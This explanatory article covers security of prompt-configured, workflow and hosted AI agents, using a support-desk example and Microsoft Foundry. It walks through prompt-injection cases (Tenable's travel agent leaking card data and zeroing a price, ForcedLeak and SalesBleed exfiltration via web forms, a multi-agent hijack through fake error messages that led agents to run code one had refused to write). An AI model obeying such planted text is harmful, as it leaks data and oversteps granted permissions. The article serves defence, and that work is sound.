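# Security of declarative, workflow and hosted AI agents

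## The three forms of agent and how to compare their security

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can search a database, send an email or move money, so anyone who can influence the model's output may also be able to use those tools. Agent security deals with how attackers get that influence, what they can do with it and which controls limit the damage.

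Developers build agents in three main forms. They can fill in settings (a prompt, a model, a list of tools) and let a provider run the result. They can write a workflow file that coordinates several agents. Or they can write the agent as their own code and give the provider a container image, which packages the program with the libraries it needs. The forms differ in how much the customer writes and how much the provider runs. The form with the least customer code is not necessarily the safest, because less code leaves fewer places for bugs but also fewer places for the customer to add checks.

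### How an agent handles a request

Foundry Agent Service is the part of Microsoft's Foundry cloud platform that runs agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, every agent has three components. The model supplies reasoning and language, the instructions set goals and limits, and the tools give access to data or actions, such as a search, a file operation or a call to another company's software. The harness is the software that connects these components, runs the loop of model and tool calls, and keeps the agent's working context.

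A company's support desk will serve as a running example. Customers send in tickets by email or through a web form. Support staff use a chat window to ask the agent to deal with a ticket, and the agent can read the ticket, look up the customer's record and issue a refund. Companies already use agents this way. A Microsoft training course mentions that the cinema chain Cineplex has an agent process refund requests.

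Suppose an employee asks the agent to handle a complaint about a double charge. The harness combines the instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the new request into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with a structured request to call the ticket-reading tool. The harness checks that the agent has this tool, calls the ticket system with a stored credential, adds the ticket's text to the context and calls the model again. The second reply may contain a call to fetch the customer's record, and the third a call to refund 40 dollars. When a reply contains only plain text, the harness shows it to the employee and stops.

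The model never accesses the payment system directly. It produces text, and the harness turns that text into a payment, so a misled model can do only what the harness will carry out. But the harness will carry out a refund prompted by a sentence in the ticket as well as one the employee wanted, unless it has a rule to distinguish them.

Harnesses have grown large. InfoQ's *Microsoft Agent Framework Harness and Hosted Agents Reach General Availability* (2026) describes the one that Microsoft ships with Agent Framework, its open-source library for building agents. By default, the harness calls tools, saves the history, shortens the context when it grows too long, asks for approval of tool calls and records what happened. Shell commands and file access stay off until a developer turns them on, and the framework then emits a warning. InfoQ also cites an estimate by VILA-Lab, a research group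 at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, that 98.4% of the code in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code is harness and 1.6% is AI decision logic. The group counted lines in a leaked bundle that included generated and minified code, so the percentages are not precise to the decimal place, but the count would have to be badly wrong for harness not to make up most of the code.

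The choice of harness can matter even when the model stays the same. Aqib Sherwani, an architect at Microsoft, ran one model in two Microsoft-owned harnesses, and both reached the same answers in the same number of steps. But Agent Framework stopped a runaway loop after 40 round trips, while the GitHub Copilot SDK, with the host program's stopping controls switched off, let one run to 300. This is an in-house comparison of two products, and the Copilot SDK expects its host to stop such loops. Customers need to know about assumptions like this, and who supplies the harness is one of the main differences between the forms of agent.

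### What the customer writes and what the provider runs

A **prompt-configured agent** is a single agent for which the customer supplies only settings: model, instructions and tools. Microsoft calls it a prompt agent. The provider runs the harness, which calls the model, invokes tools and returns their results to the model. In this form, the support desk is a page of settings with three tools and an instruction such as "refund duplicate charges up to 100 dollars". The limit is only a sentence in the prompt, so the model will usually follow it but may not. A customer who wants to guarantee the limit has to enforce it outside the prompt, for instance in the payment system behind the refund tool.

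A **workflow agent** consists of several agents and steps coordinated by a definition that sets their order, branches and approvals. The definition is usually a file in YAML, a plain-text data format. According to Microsoft's documentation, Foundry customers arrange nodes on a canvas or edit the YAML directly. A node can invoke an agent, test a condition, set a variable or ask a person a question. The provider runs the engine that reads the file and the harness of each agent in it. In this form, the support desk has a triage agent that labels each ticket. The workflow sends technical questions to an agent that can only draft replies, and billing questions to an agent that has the refund tool, with a pause for human approval before any money moves. A Microsoft exercise uses a more cautious design, in which the workflow flags billing tickets for escalation and removes them from the automated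 path.

A **hosted agent** is the developer's own code, packaged as a container image and run on the provider's machines. Microsoft describes this as a managed container service. The support desk could be a Python program that calls the model, reads the reply and uses an if-statement to refuse any refund above 100 dollars before it contacts the payment system. The developer can write the harness or adopt one from a framework. Either way, the developer also chooses the library that opens ticket attachments and has to keep it up to date.

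The first two forms are declarative, meaning the customer states settings or steps as data instead of writing code. The table shows who is responsible for each part.

| Part | Prompt-configured | Workflow | Hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Customer | Customer, for each agent | Customer |
| Choice of the next step | Model, inside the provider's loop | Customer's file, then the model inside each agent | Customer's code, as far as it does not leave the choice to the model |
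| Harness | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Program code and libraries of the agent | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Machines and scaling | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Which tools and data the agent may use | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The last row is easy to overlook when a product is advertised as fully managed. Microsoft's *AI on Azure* (2026) states that the customer still has to decide which tools an agent may call, which data it may retrieve and how to authorise a user. The row for machines has an exception. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Microsoft had a limited preview for running hosted agents on a customer's own clusters. A customer who does this takes on part of the provider's responsibilities.

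Real systems mix the forms. The agents inside a workflow are usually prompt-configured, and a hosted agent's code can contain a workflow. A workflow file also doesn't always fix the order of steps. Foundry's "group chat" template, for example, passes control between agents according to context or rules, so a model decides part of the routing.

### Where the division comes from and how it stands now

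The three-way division comes from Microsoft, which has changed how it groups the types over time. Microsoft's *What is Foundry Agent Service?* sorted an agent's instructions into declarative and hosted, with prompt-based and workflow agents both under "declarative". In January 2026, *Architecting Trust* (Nagdev and Singh, 2026), a security framework on Microsoft's Defender for Cloud blog, adopted the same scheme. By June 2026, Microsoft's overview of the service had dropped the term "declarative" as a category and listed prompt, workflow and hosted agents separately, with the last two marked as previews (unfinished products offered for trial).

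Both previews began at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2025, where the company announced multi-agent workflows and showed a first version of hosted agents. In April 2026, Microsoft relaunched hosted agents with a separate sandbox for every session (Microsoft, 2026). It made them generally available on July 9, according to Brady's September instalment of the Foundry series. Workflow agents never left preview. Microsoft's *Create agents with the Foundry Toolkit* lists only two agent types and gives December 1, 2026 as the retirement date for declarative workflows in Foundry.

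Microsoft had stopped presenting workflows as a choice before that date. *AI on Azure*, from October 30, lists prompt agents, voice-based prompt agents and hosted agents. In *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026*, Hollan (2026) says developers can start with either a prompt agent on the new Microsoft Copilot harness, which Microsoft runs for them, or a hosted agent. A team that starts a project on Foundry in December 2026 should plan for prompt agents and hosted agents.

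The workflow file can still be used to orchestrate agents after the product is retired. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) published a support-desk router in which Agent Framework loads a YAML file inside the customer's own program, while the agents named in the file stay in Foundry. However, the retirement moves the engine that reads the file from the provider's side to the customer's, so the customer becomes responsible for patching it.

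Other companies have offered the same forms, and their workflow builders have fared no better. In October 2025 OpenAI launched Agent Builder, which the AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* entry describes as a visual canvas for multi-step agent workflows. Eight months later OpenAI announced that it would close the product on November 30, 2026, a date also given on its *Deprecations* page. The update to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) directs customers to two replacements: the Agents SDK, a code library, for workflows that should continue as code, and Workspace Agents in ChatGPT for work that a natural-language prompt can describe. These correspond roughly to the hosted and prompt-configured forms, although the SDK does not include hosting. Brady's walk-through for Foundry shows how to deploy code written with the SDK as a hosted agent. OpenAI set the same closing date for its stored, reusable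 prompts and told customers to move the text into their application code, so the simplest kind of declarative definition is not permanent either.

Flowise, a workflow builder that the software company Workday bought in August 2025, is also closing, with end of life on August 31, 2026. *AI Agent Builder Sunset* (Lebedel, 2026) reports the founders' explanation that developers increasingly give complex tasks to coding agents, and that rigid low-code workflows soon reach their limit. Lebedel also notes that a team can rebuild a workflow's steps elsewhere in an afternoon, but has to grant its permissions in other systems again, and the log of past actions stays with the vendor that is closing. Migration therefore affects security, because somebody in a hurry decides again what an agent may do. Lebedel's employer, StackOne, sells a product for managing connections between agents and other systems,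 which is a reason to discount the article's sales advice but not its observation about permissions and logs.

### Attack surfaces, attackers and four questions

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence a system or take something from it. What Nagdev and Singh call an agent's "surface area" includes the model, the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tools and the data that the agent retrieves. Every agent has these four parts, so a comparison of the forms must also cover the parts that vary: the harness, the engine that reads a workflow file, the libraries in a container image, and the place where the provider stores the definition it uses to build the agent.

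A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The support desk has one where a ticket from a stranger enters the model's context and another where the model's output becomes an instruction to the payment system. Attacks on agents typically cross the first kind of boundary to reach the second.

Attackers usually use prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow their instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Injection works because the model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's ticket as parts of one text, and it cannot reliably treat the first as instructions and the second as information. Training and filters make injection less likely to succeed but do not rule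 it out.

How far a prompt injection goes depends on the agent's permissions, tools and memory. Nagdev and Singh describe a scenario in which an agent finds a hidden message on a website while searching the web. The message leads the agent to act as a system administrator, which its overly broad permissions allow. The agent writes a script that appears to tidy up logs but sends out database keys, and its code tool runs the script unchecked. It then saves a note in its long-term memory to use the script again. Only the first step is prompt injection. The later steps depend on excessive permissions, a tool that runs unreviewed code and a memory that accepts anything, and a customer or provider could have fixed any of these.

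Four kinds of attacker matter for the support desk:

- **An outsider who writes content the agent reads.** Anyone who can send in a ticket belongs here. Such a person has no account and never talks to the agent directly.
- **A user.** An employee with a legitimate login may try to see the records of customers whose cases belong to someone else, or to talk the agent into a refund for a friend.
- **An insider who can edit the agent.** This person has no need to trick the model, because they can rewrite its instructions, add a tool or delete an approval step. On Foundry, the Contributor role on a project is enough to edit a workflow.
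- **A supplier of a component.** The supplier may be malicious or may itself have fallen to an attacker. Microsoft's course gives the example of a compromised third-party plugin that brings malicious code into an agent's workflow.

One person can fill two of these roles, and an outsider who steals an employee's password becomes a user. Separating the roles still helps, because a control that stops one attacker may not stop another. For example, a filter that catches hidden instructions in tickets won't stop an insider who edits the prompt.

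The three forms can be compared on any surface by asking who can write to it, what acts on it, with whose permissions, and what can stop it. For example, anyone with an email address can write the text of a ticket. A model acts on that text in all three forms. In a workflow, the engine may also act on it if a condition or formula in the file uses the ticket's words, and in a hosted agent, so does whatever library opens the attachments. A resulting refund goes out with the permissions of either the agent's own account or the employee who asked, depending on how the customer connected the payment system. Content filters and a cap in the payment system can stop the refund in every form. A workflow can also stop it with an approval step, and a hosted program with an if-statement, if somebody wrote one.

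The 100-dollar refund limit is also a surface, and the answers differ more sharply here. In the prompt-configured desk, the limit is one of many sentences the model acts on, so a cleverly worded ticket can lead the model to ignore it. In the hosted desk, the program enforces the limit by comparing two numbers, so the ticket's wording can't change the result as long as the program takes the amount from the actual payment request and not from the model's description of it. An insider with edit rights can raise the limit in either desk.

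## The prompt-configured agent

A single request to the prompt-configured support desk shows why a sentence in the prompt can't guarantee the 100-dollar refund limit.

### What the model receives in one turn

The harness joins the saved instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation into one input for the model. Each tool description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the parameters it accepts, such as a charge number and an amount. If the company has connected a knowledge source, such as a folder of refund policies, a search finds the passages that best match the request, and the harness adds them to the input.

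The model reads all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and continues it token by token. In training it has learned to write a tool call where one seems useful. A tool call consists of a tool's name and a value for each parameter. The harness makes the call and appends the result to the same sequence. By the time the model proposes a refund, the sequence contains text from the person who set up the agent, from the employee, from the people who wrote the policy folder and from the stranger who sent the ticket.

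Harnesses label these parts. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a guide to the risks of agents, recommends separating the system instructions from all other input, often with special control tokens. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark. A model learns to give more weight to text under the "system" label, but other text can overcome this tendency. Databases have a stricter separation. A program can send a database the command first and the user's data separately, so a surname that contains a command is still treated as a surname. The language models behind today's agents have no separate channel for data, so a sentence in a ticket can influence everything the model writes after it.

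The refund limit is weak for the same reason, and the harness can't enforce it because it doesn't interpret the instructions. The harness may check that the refund amount is a number, since the tool's description specifies one, but 400 would pass that check. If someone writes in the ticket that the finance department has approved an exception, the model has to weigh that text against the text of its instructions, and it will sometimes choose wrongly.

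An indirect prompt injection exploits this in stages. The planted text does nothing until an employee's ordinary request makes the harness fetch it, perhaps days later. The model then treats the text as part of its task. To do harm, the attack also needs an effect outside the model, either a tool call that changes something or a route that carries information to the attacker. Google's examples of such routes include an email, a shared document, a web address with data written into it and an image in the agent's answer. The chat window fetches the image without a click from whatever address the answer gives, and that address can contain a customer's details.

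### The settings a customer controls

Developers who build declarative agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot control the instructions, knowledge sources and connections to external tools, according to Microsoft's *Declarative agent architecture*. Microsoft controls the harness, the model and the security features. Foundry customers also choose the model. On any of these platforms, someone on the customer's side decides who may use the agent and whether they have to sign in.

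Each of these settings exposes the agent to different people. Users can often get a model to reveal its instructions, so a password written there is not secret. A knowledge source is read-only for the agent, but anyone who can edit a document in the folder can add text to the model's input. The tool connections determine how much an injection can achieve. A tool's description is also part of the input, and Google warns that a deceptive description on a third-party tool can lead an agent to take harmful actions. The sharing and sign-in settings determine who can type to the agent and so attempt a direct injection.

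In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers described ten misconfigurations they repeatedly see in agents made with Copilot Studio, the company's no-code agent builder. Several involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The table groups the ten by type of setting.

| Setting | Misconfigurations | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing and sign-in | Agent open to the whole organisation; no sign-in; agent runs with its maker's own account | People reach data and actions that their own accounts would not allow |
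| Tools | Web requests that bypass the platform's managed connectors; email whose recipient the model chooses; MCP tools that nobody reviews | An injection sends data out or sets off a forgotten function |
| Instructions and logic | No instructions; passwords or keys pasted in as plain text | The model drifts from its purpose; anyone who can view the definition can copy the keys |
| Upkeep | Unused agents, actions and connections left active; agents whose owner has left | Old permissions remain usable and unwatched |

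Microsoft's example is a help-desk agent. A member of the support team connects it to a company database through an MCP tool to improve its answers, then decides it needs no sign-in because only colleagues will use it. Microsoft says the agent has more than half of the ten faults. These faults arose without an attack, and the security team received no alert that the agent existed.

The article doesn't say how many agents have each fault, so it is useful as a checklist but doesn't show how common the faults are. It attributes them to makers who turn off sign-in for a test and forget to turn it back on, or who never change a default, which for some tools is to use the maker's account. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by a security vendor, adds that web chat does not require sign-in by default. The customer is responsible for these settings, but safer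 defaults from the provider would prevent some of the mistakes.

Most of the fixes are simple. Microsoft recommends sharing agents only with groups that need them, requiring sign-in, restricting email to fixed recipients or approved domains, and moving keys into a dedicated store. It also recommends clear instructions, which help the model stay on task but can't enforce anything. None of the ten faults concerns who can write the content that an agent reads, although the attacks on Salesforce described below began with that content.

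### Tenable's travel agent

In December 2025 the security company Tenable published an experiment with a Copilot Studio agent that it had built. According to Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the agent took travel bookings without human help. It could create, look up and edit reservations, and quote prices for extras such as a spa day. The reservations were in a SharePoint file that the researchers had filled with invented names and credit card numbers. SecurityBrief UK reports that the agent's instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before it shared any information or changed a booking.

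The attacker in this test was a customer chatting with the agent, so the injection was direct. The researchers asked the agent which tools it had, and it refused to answer. They then worded the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions, and the agent listed every action it could perform.

Next they asked for other people's bookings. Tenable had given the agent SharePoint's "get item" action but not "get items", expecting this to limit each customer to one reservation at a time. However, the limit applied to each call, and nothing limited the number of calls. When asked for reservations 23 to 25, without any trick wording, the agent ran the action once for each number and returned all three records with their credit card details.

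In the last step, the researchers got a free holiday by asking the agent to change the price from 1,000 dollars to zero. Customers could change their travel dates or the number of guests through SharePoint's "update item" action, which could write to every field of the record, including the price.

Tenable reports no fix by Microsoft, and it is hard to say what Microsoft would have fixed, since each action did what its settings allowed. The identity check failed because it was only an instruction in the prompt, and no tool checked whether the reservation belonged to the person asking for it. Tenable advises mapping the systems an agent can reach, splitting up data stores that mix sensitive and ordinary records, limiting write access to the fields a task needs, and monitoring prompts and actions. It sells a product for this monitoring. In the experiment, a careful prompt didn't make up for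 giving the agent a tool that could write to the price field. The experiment involved one agent with fake data, so it can't show how often real agents fail this way.

### ForcedLeak and its successors

ForcedLeak was an indirect attack, and the provider was partly at fault. Customers of the software company Salesforce use its Agentforce platform to build agents that work with their sales records. Many also use Web-to-Lead, which puts a form on a public website and saves whatever a visitor enters as a sales lead. Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, describes how the security company Noma combined the two.

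Noma's researchers first checked whether an Agentforce agent would answer questions unrelated to sales. It did, which suggested that it would also follow unrelated instructions. They then found a field in the form, meant for a free description, that could hold a long text. Finally, they worked out what an employee would naturally ask about a new lead, because the planted text would do nothing until somebody asked the agent to process it. When an employee did, the agent carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's. It searched the sales records and put what it found into the address of an image.

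Salesforce's pages load content only from a list of approved domains, which should have blocked the image request. But one domain on the list had expired and was for sale. Anyone who bought it would have controlled an address that Salesforce still allowed, and the researchers used it to show that data could leave Salesforce.

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025. Salesforce bought back the domain, and on September 8 it began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for agents' output. Noma published its findings on September 25. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10. Noma demonstrated the flaw in its own test set-up, and Martin mentions no theft from a real company.

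Salesforce's customers could not have known about the expired domain, and using a web form with an agent is ordinary practice. They could have reduced the damage by narrowing which records the agent could search. Noma listed the agent's broad search scope and the unfiltered form field among the causes. Salesforce's patch stopped the agent from sending its output to untrusted addresses, but a planted instruction could still reach the model.

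That repair held for less than a year. In June 2026 Zenity, another security company, reported a new chain of weaknesses, which it named SalesBleed, to Salesforce. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack through the same kind of web form. The attacker again needed no account, and an agent processing a lead again followed the instructions in it. This time the data got past the trusted-address control through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a domain name. Zenity used its planted text to request company names and deal sizes, but it could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. Salesforce finished repairing the control on August 18, and Zenity published its report on September 24.

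Microsoft's platform had a similar problem. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, records that Capsule Security extracted data from both Copilot Studio and Agentforce through public forms, and that both companies issued patches. According to Adversa AI, one Copilot Studio flaw allowed text in a SharePoint form field to override the agent's instructions and make it send data out through a connected email action. Tenable's database record for this flaw, *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), rates its severity at 7.5 and lists it as exploitable without a login.

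Experienced developers also produce such flaws. Microsoft's own engineers and security staff build Microsoft 365 Copilot, but on December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three ways to use an email to steal data from it without the victim clicking anything.

### Filters and narrower tools

Providers usually respond to injection with filters. An input filter is a classifier, often a smaller model, that scores a message, document or tool result for signs of an injection before it reaches the main model. An output filter checks what the agent is about to show or send and removes things like card numbers or links to unknown sites. Salesforce's trusted-address control is an output filter.

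Input filters work best against attacks that resemble those their developers have seen, and less well when an attacker can reword the text until it passes. For example, Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes how the company took data from a Copilot Studio agent in 2025 and reported the flaw to Microsoft, which classed it as critical and issued a fix within two months. The original attack text then stopped working, but Zenity's tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier that recognised it, and Zenity warned customers not to conclude that their agents were safe. A filter also has to be set to block what it detects. Adversa AI writes that in the SharePoint form attack, the defences detected the data theft but didn't stop it.

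An attacker can also keep trying. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts, someone who sends 500 differently worded tickets can expect about five to get through. A stricter filter would block more honest tickets, particularly at a support desk, where they are full of requests such as "cancel this and refund me" that can look much like injections. A filter is still worth having, because it stops careless attackers and can alert the security team to persistent ones, but the company should assume that some injections will reach the model.

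Tools offer firmer limits, and the simplest is a short tool list. An agent with no email tool can't email anyone, even if a ticket contains instructions to do so. Google recommends giving an agent only the tools and permissions its work requires, and adjusting them to each request. The support desk could have one agent that summarises tickets and whose only tool reads them, and another that makes refunds and starts only when an employee requests one.

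A company can also narrow what each tool accepts. Tenable's agent would have had trouble giving away a holiday if its editing tool had accepted only travel dates and the number of guests. The narrowest refund tool takes a charge number instead of an amount, and the payment system looks up what the person paid. A tool that looks up "my reservation" can take the customer's identity from the sign-in, so nothing written in the chat can change whose reservation it returns.

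Before it pays a refund, the payment system itself can confirm that the charge is a duplicate, is below 100 dollars and has not already been refunded. These checks run in ordinary code that never reads the ticket, so even an attacker who completely controls the model can use the refund tool only to refund genuine duplicates under 100 dollars. Google also recommends user approval for actions that change data, which helps if users can see what they are approving.

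In a prompt-configured agent, the customer has no code of their own between the model and the tool, so these checks have to go into the tool or a service in front of it. Ready-made connector actions, such as SharePoint's "update item", tend to be broad. A company that wants a narrower one may have to write a small program or, as Tenable suggests, store the price where the agent can't write to it. Making the tools safe can take longer than the afternoon needed to set up the agent.

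Zenity's analysis of SalesBleed found that the attack needed an agent that reads text from outsiders, has access to sensitive records and shows links or images in its answers. Removing any one of these stops the attack. A support desk agent has to read outsiders' text, but its answers can leave out images and clickable links, and its lookup tool can return only the record of the person who sent the ticket.

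### Microsoft's Copilot harness

All of these controls rely on the assumption that a prompt-configured agent is simple, with a handful of tools that the customer chose and can examine one by one. Microsoft's page on declarative agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot describes an especially restricted version. Retrieval and tool calls happen in a fixed sequence without loops, and the agent has to finish within 45 seconds. Microsoft says this design ensures consistent performance and security but rules out complex work. It also gives a hijacked model very few steps in which to do damage. Foundry's prompt agents were already less restricted, since they can call several tools in a row.

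On October 28, 2026, Microsoft removed many of the remaining restrictions for customers who want more capable agents. *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry Agent Service* (Hollan, 2026) presents a managed harness for agents that customers define entirely through settings. Microsoft runs the loop and a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can work with files and run code. The agent can start other agents, called subagents, and delegate parts of a task to them. Customers can add skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and supporting files for a particular procedure. The harness was still in public preview in mid-November, according to Hollan's Ignite post. A related harness for Copilot Studio has already left preview, according to *Copilot Studio's New Harness* (powerplatstack).

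One checkbox turns on the Copilot harness. Collier (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry*, ticked it while creating a prompt agent and found built-in tools for reading and writing files, using the web, running shell commands and starting subagents. A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, so an agent that has one can do nearly anything the sandbox permits. Collier asked for a table of the ten largest cities in Ohio with each city's share of the state's population. The log showed that the agent handed the research to a subagent and ran Python code to work out the percentages, though Collier had written no code.

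A reviewer can no longer tell from the tool list what such an agent can do. Unlike "issue a refund", which describes one action, "run a shell command" covers every program in the sandbox and every script the model can write there. Narrowing the parameters doesn't help much, because the shell's parameter is the command itself. Suppose the support desk agent uses the harness to compare long billing files. A sentence planted in a ticket could lead the agent to gather the customer records it has already fetched into one file and try to upload it. The agent has no upload tool, but a short script can upload the file if the network rules allow the connection.

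Prompt-configured agents can now also contain code that the customer has to look after. A skill can include scripts, and Collier notes that a customer can write a skill, upload one as a file or choose one from a catalogue. Uploading a skill from elsewhere means installing a stranger's program, much as adding a library to a hosted agent does, so the company has to review skills as it would review code. Hollan says the harness supports keeping the agent's definition and skills in source control. This makes such a review possible but doesn't ensure that it happens.

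An injection can also last longer if the agent writes files. In an ordinary turn, the influence of planted text usually ends with the conversation. An agent that writes files can copy the planted instruction into its notes and reread it later in a long task, after the original ticket has dropped out of the context. It can also pass the instruction to a subagent as part of an assignment, and the subagent cannot tell that it came from a stranger.

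The provider still runs the machines and the loop. Collier says Microsoft built the harness on what used to be the GitHub Copilot SDK, which relies on its host program to stop runaway loops. In Foundry, Microsoft is the host, and Hollan says the harness works within configured limits. Microsoft (2026) adds that each instance of an agent runs in its own sandbox, and that customers can give the agent its own identity and restrict its network traffic to approved addresses. The sandbox protects Microsoft's machines and other customers from the agent's commands, but it doesn't protect the records the agent has brought into it, so the network restriction is one of the most important settings.

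The checks in the payment system work as before, because that system is outside the sandbox and doesn't depend on how the agent produced its request. Leaving the checkbox empty is the safest choice for a support desk that only reads tickets, looks up customers and refunds duplicate charges. A desk that needs to process files can use the harness, but the company should then give it the same security review as a program, even though nobody there has written one. Collier expects the harness to remove some of the need for custom code, and teams that would have written a hosted agent, with a developer reading every change, may now tick the box instead.

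## Workflow agents and the path that work takes between agents

In a prompt-configured agent, the model decides what to do next after every tool result. A workflow file fixes some of those decisions in advance, so people can check the order of the steps. However, an attacker may have written some of the text that passes from one step to the next.

### Microsoft's support router, line by line

The router that Microsoft published in July 2026 sorts requests much as the support desk in the running example does. Microsoft's *Move Agent Orchestration/Workflows out of Code with Agent Framework Declarative Workflows 1.0* (2026) contains the whole definition, which takes fewer than 40 lines of YAML. In plain words, it works like this:

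1. The first line marks the file as a workflow. A trigger called `OnConversationStart` makes the engine begin when a conversation begins.
2. Under `actions` comes the list of steps, which the engine runs from top to bottom. The first step invokes `TriageAgent` and connects it to the current conversation, which contains the customer's request.
3. The engine saves the triage agent's reply in `Local.Triage`. This is a variable, a named slot in the workflow's memory that later steps can read.
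4. An `If` step tests whether the `Category` field of the saved reply equals "Billing". If it does, the engine invokes `BillingAgent`.
5. If it doesn't, a second `If` step tests for "Sales" and invokes `SalesAgent`.
6. Any other value sends the request to `SupportAgent`.

The last rule also sends any misspelled or invented category to the support agent. In the running example, that agent can only draft replies, so an unexpected value does little harm. If the file had made billing the default, every unexpected value would reach the agent that can issue refunds.

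The workflow file names the agents but doesn't contain their instructions or tools. Microsoft recommends the format partly because product owners can review a workflow without reading code. They can review the routing this way, but they can't tell from the file that `BillingAgent` can move money.

### Control flow and data flow

Control flow determines which step runs next, and data flow is the information passed between steps. The router's file fixes most of the control flow. A ticket can go to billing, sales or support, and no wording can add a fourth route or make the support agent hand over to the billing agent. In a single prompt-configured agent with the same tools, a planted sentence could lead the model to call any of them in any order.

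The file does not clean the data. A specialist agent needs the ticket, or at least a summary of it, to do its job. If a ticket about a double charge also contains an injection, the workflow correctly routes the ticket to the billing agent and delivers the injection with it.

Fixed routes still help security teams because they can be listed. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts systems by how freely a model can choose the next step. In a fixed chain, or one that branches but never loops back, a designer can trace every path and find those where untrusted text reaches a sensitive tool. Sometimes it is enough to reorder the steps so that the sensitive tool runs before the untrusted text arrives. Once a model can loop and revise its own plan, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, and listing them becomes impractical. For these systems, NVIDIA recommends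 cleaning untrusted data on arrival and, where possible, taint tracing, which marks a run as soon as it has read untrusted data and from then on blocks sensitive tools or asks for new authorisation.

The router has only three paths between agents, but inside each agent the provider's harness runs its usual loop, so the billing agent can call its tools in any order and as often as the harness allows. Microsoft's *Declarative Workflows* describes a `GotoAction` step that jumps back to an earlier step, so a workflow file can also contain loops. The company can therefore list the paths to check which agents a ticket can reach, but it has to assess separately what each agent can do once the ticket arrives.

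Foundry's group chat template lets models make more of the routing decisions, so it is harder to predict than the sequential workflows that Microsoft's *Identify Workflow Patterns* recommends as a starting point. Many multi-agent systems instead have an orchestrator, an agent that breaks a task down, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their answers. An orchestrator can handle an unexpected ticket, such as a billing question that turns out to be a technical fault. But it reads the other agents' reports to decide what to do next, so text from a ticket can influence which agent gets the work next as well as the content of the answer.

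### How a ticket can influence several agents

Even in a fixed workflow, a model's output can decide which branch the engine takes. The router checks whether the triage agent's category is "Billing", so an attacker can try to word a ticket to make the agent choose that category. The attacker gains little here, because anyone can reach the billing agent by asking about a bill. The risk is greater when one branch has weaker controls than another. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives the example of an injection that makes a coordinator send compliance-sensitive work to a coding agent without compliance safeguards. The support desk would have a similar weakness if its workflow skipped human approval whenever the triage agent rated a refund as low-risk. A condition that protects money should test a fact from the payment system, such as the amount charged.

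An injection can also reach a second agent through the first agent's output. Microsoft's demonstration workflow for a bank stores the customer's message in a variable, passes it to a receptionist agent and then overwrites the variable with the agent's reply. The next agent to receive the variable therefore gets the receptionist's reply instead of the customer's message. If that reply repeats a planted instruction, the second agent may trust the instruction more than it would have in the customer's message. Security researchers call this weakness the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a program to use its authority on their behalf.

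Often all the agents share one conversation, so the second agent doesn't depend on a summary from the first. In a Microsoft sample for producing articles, the file gives the writer and the editor the same conversation identifier. Microsoft states that in Agent Framework's sequential orchestration, each agent can see all prior messages. This means the billing agent doesn't have to ask the customer to repeat the complaint. But limiting the triage agent's output to the word "Billing" doesn't protect the billing agent if it then reads the original ticket in the shared conversation. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* adds that one agent's long replies can push another agent's instructions out of that agent's context.

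Separate conversations reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) examined robots whose shared control program queried a language model, and found that injections could spread from one robot to another. Giving each robot its own model call made the attacks succeed less often, but some still worked.

### Experiments on hijacking a team of agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025), a paper from Cornell Tech, reports the best-known test of these weaknesses. The researchers attacked three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The AutoGen setup included agents that read files, browse the web, write code and run code. A user made an innocent request, such as asking for a description of a web page or file. The page or file contained a fake error message claiming that the agents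 could view the content only by running it as a program.

The attack worked through the agents' reports to one another. The agent that opened the file passed on the error message, which the coordinator treated as a truthful account. The coordinator then instructed the code-running agent to run the file. Running it would have given an outsider control of the user's computer, but the researchers had altered the code-running agent to record a successful attack instead of carrying it out.

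They used four models from 2024, three versions of the error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. In the main test, a malicious web page led the agents to a second file containing the attack. The attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, averaged over the models, depending on the framework and the type of coordination. The three averages reported for AutoGen seem too low. Recalculated from the results for individual models, they are 67% to 77%, and the paper seems to have swapped the reported averages with those for local files.

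When a user asked directly for the malicious program, GPT-4o never complied and GPT-4o-mini complied in 6% of trials. Ordinary injection texts succeeded at most 1% of the time. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment warning that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it.

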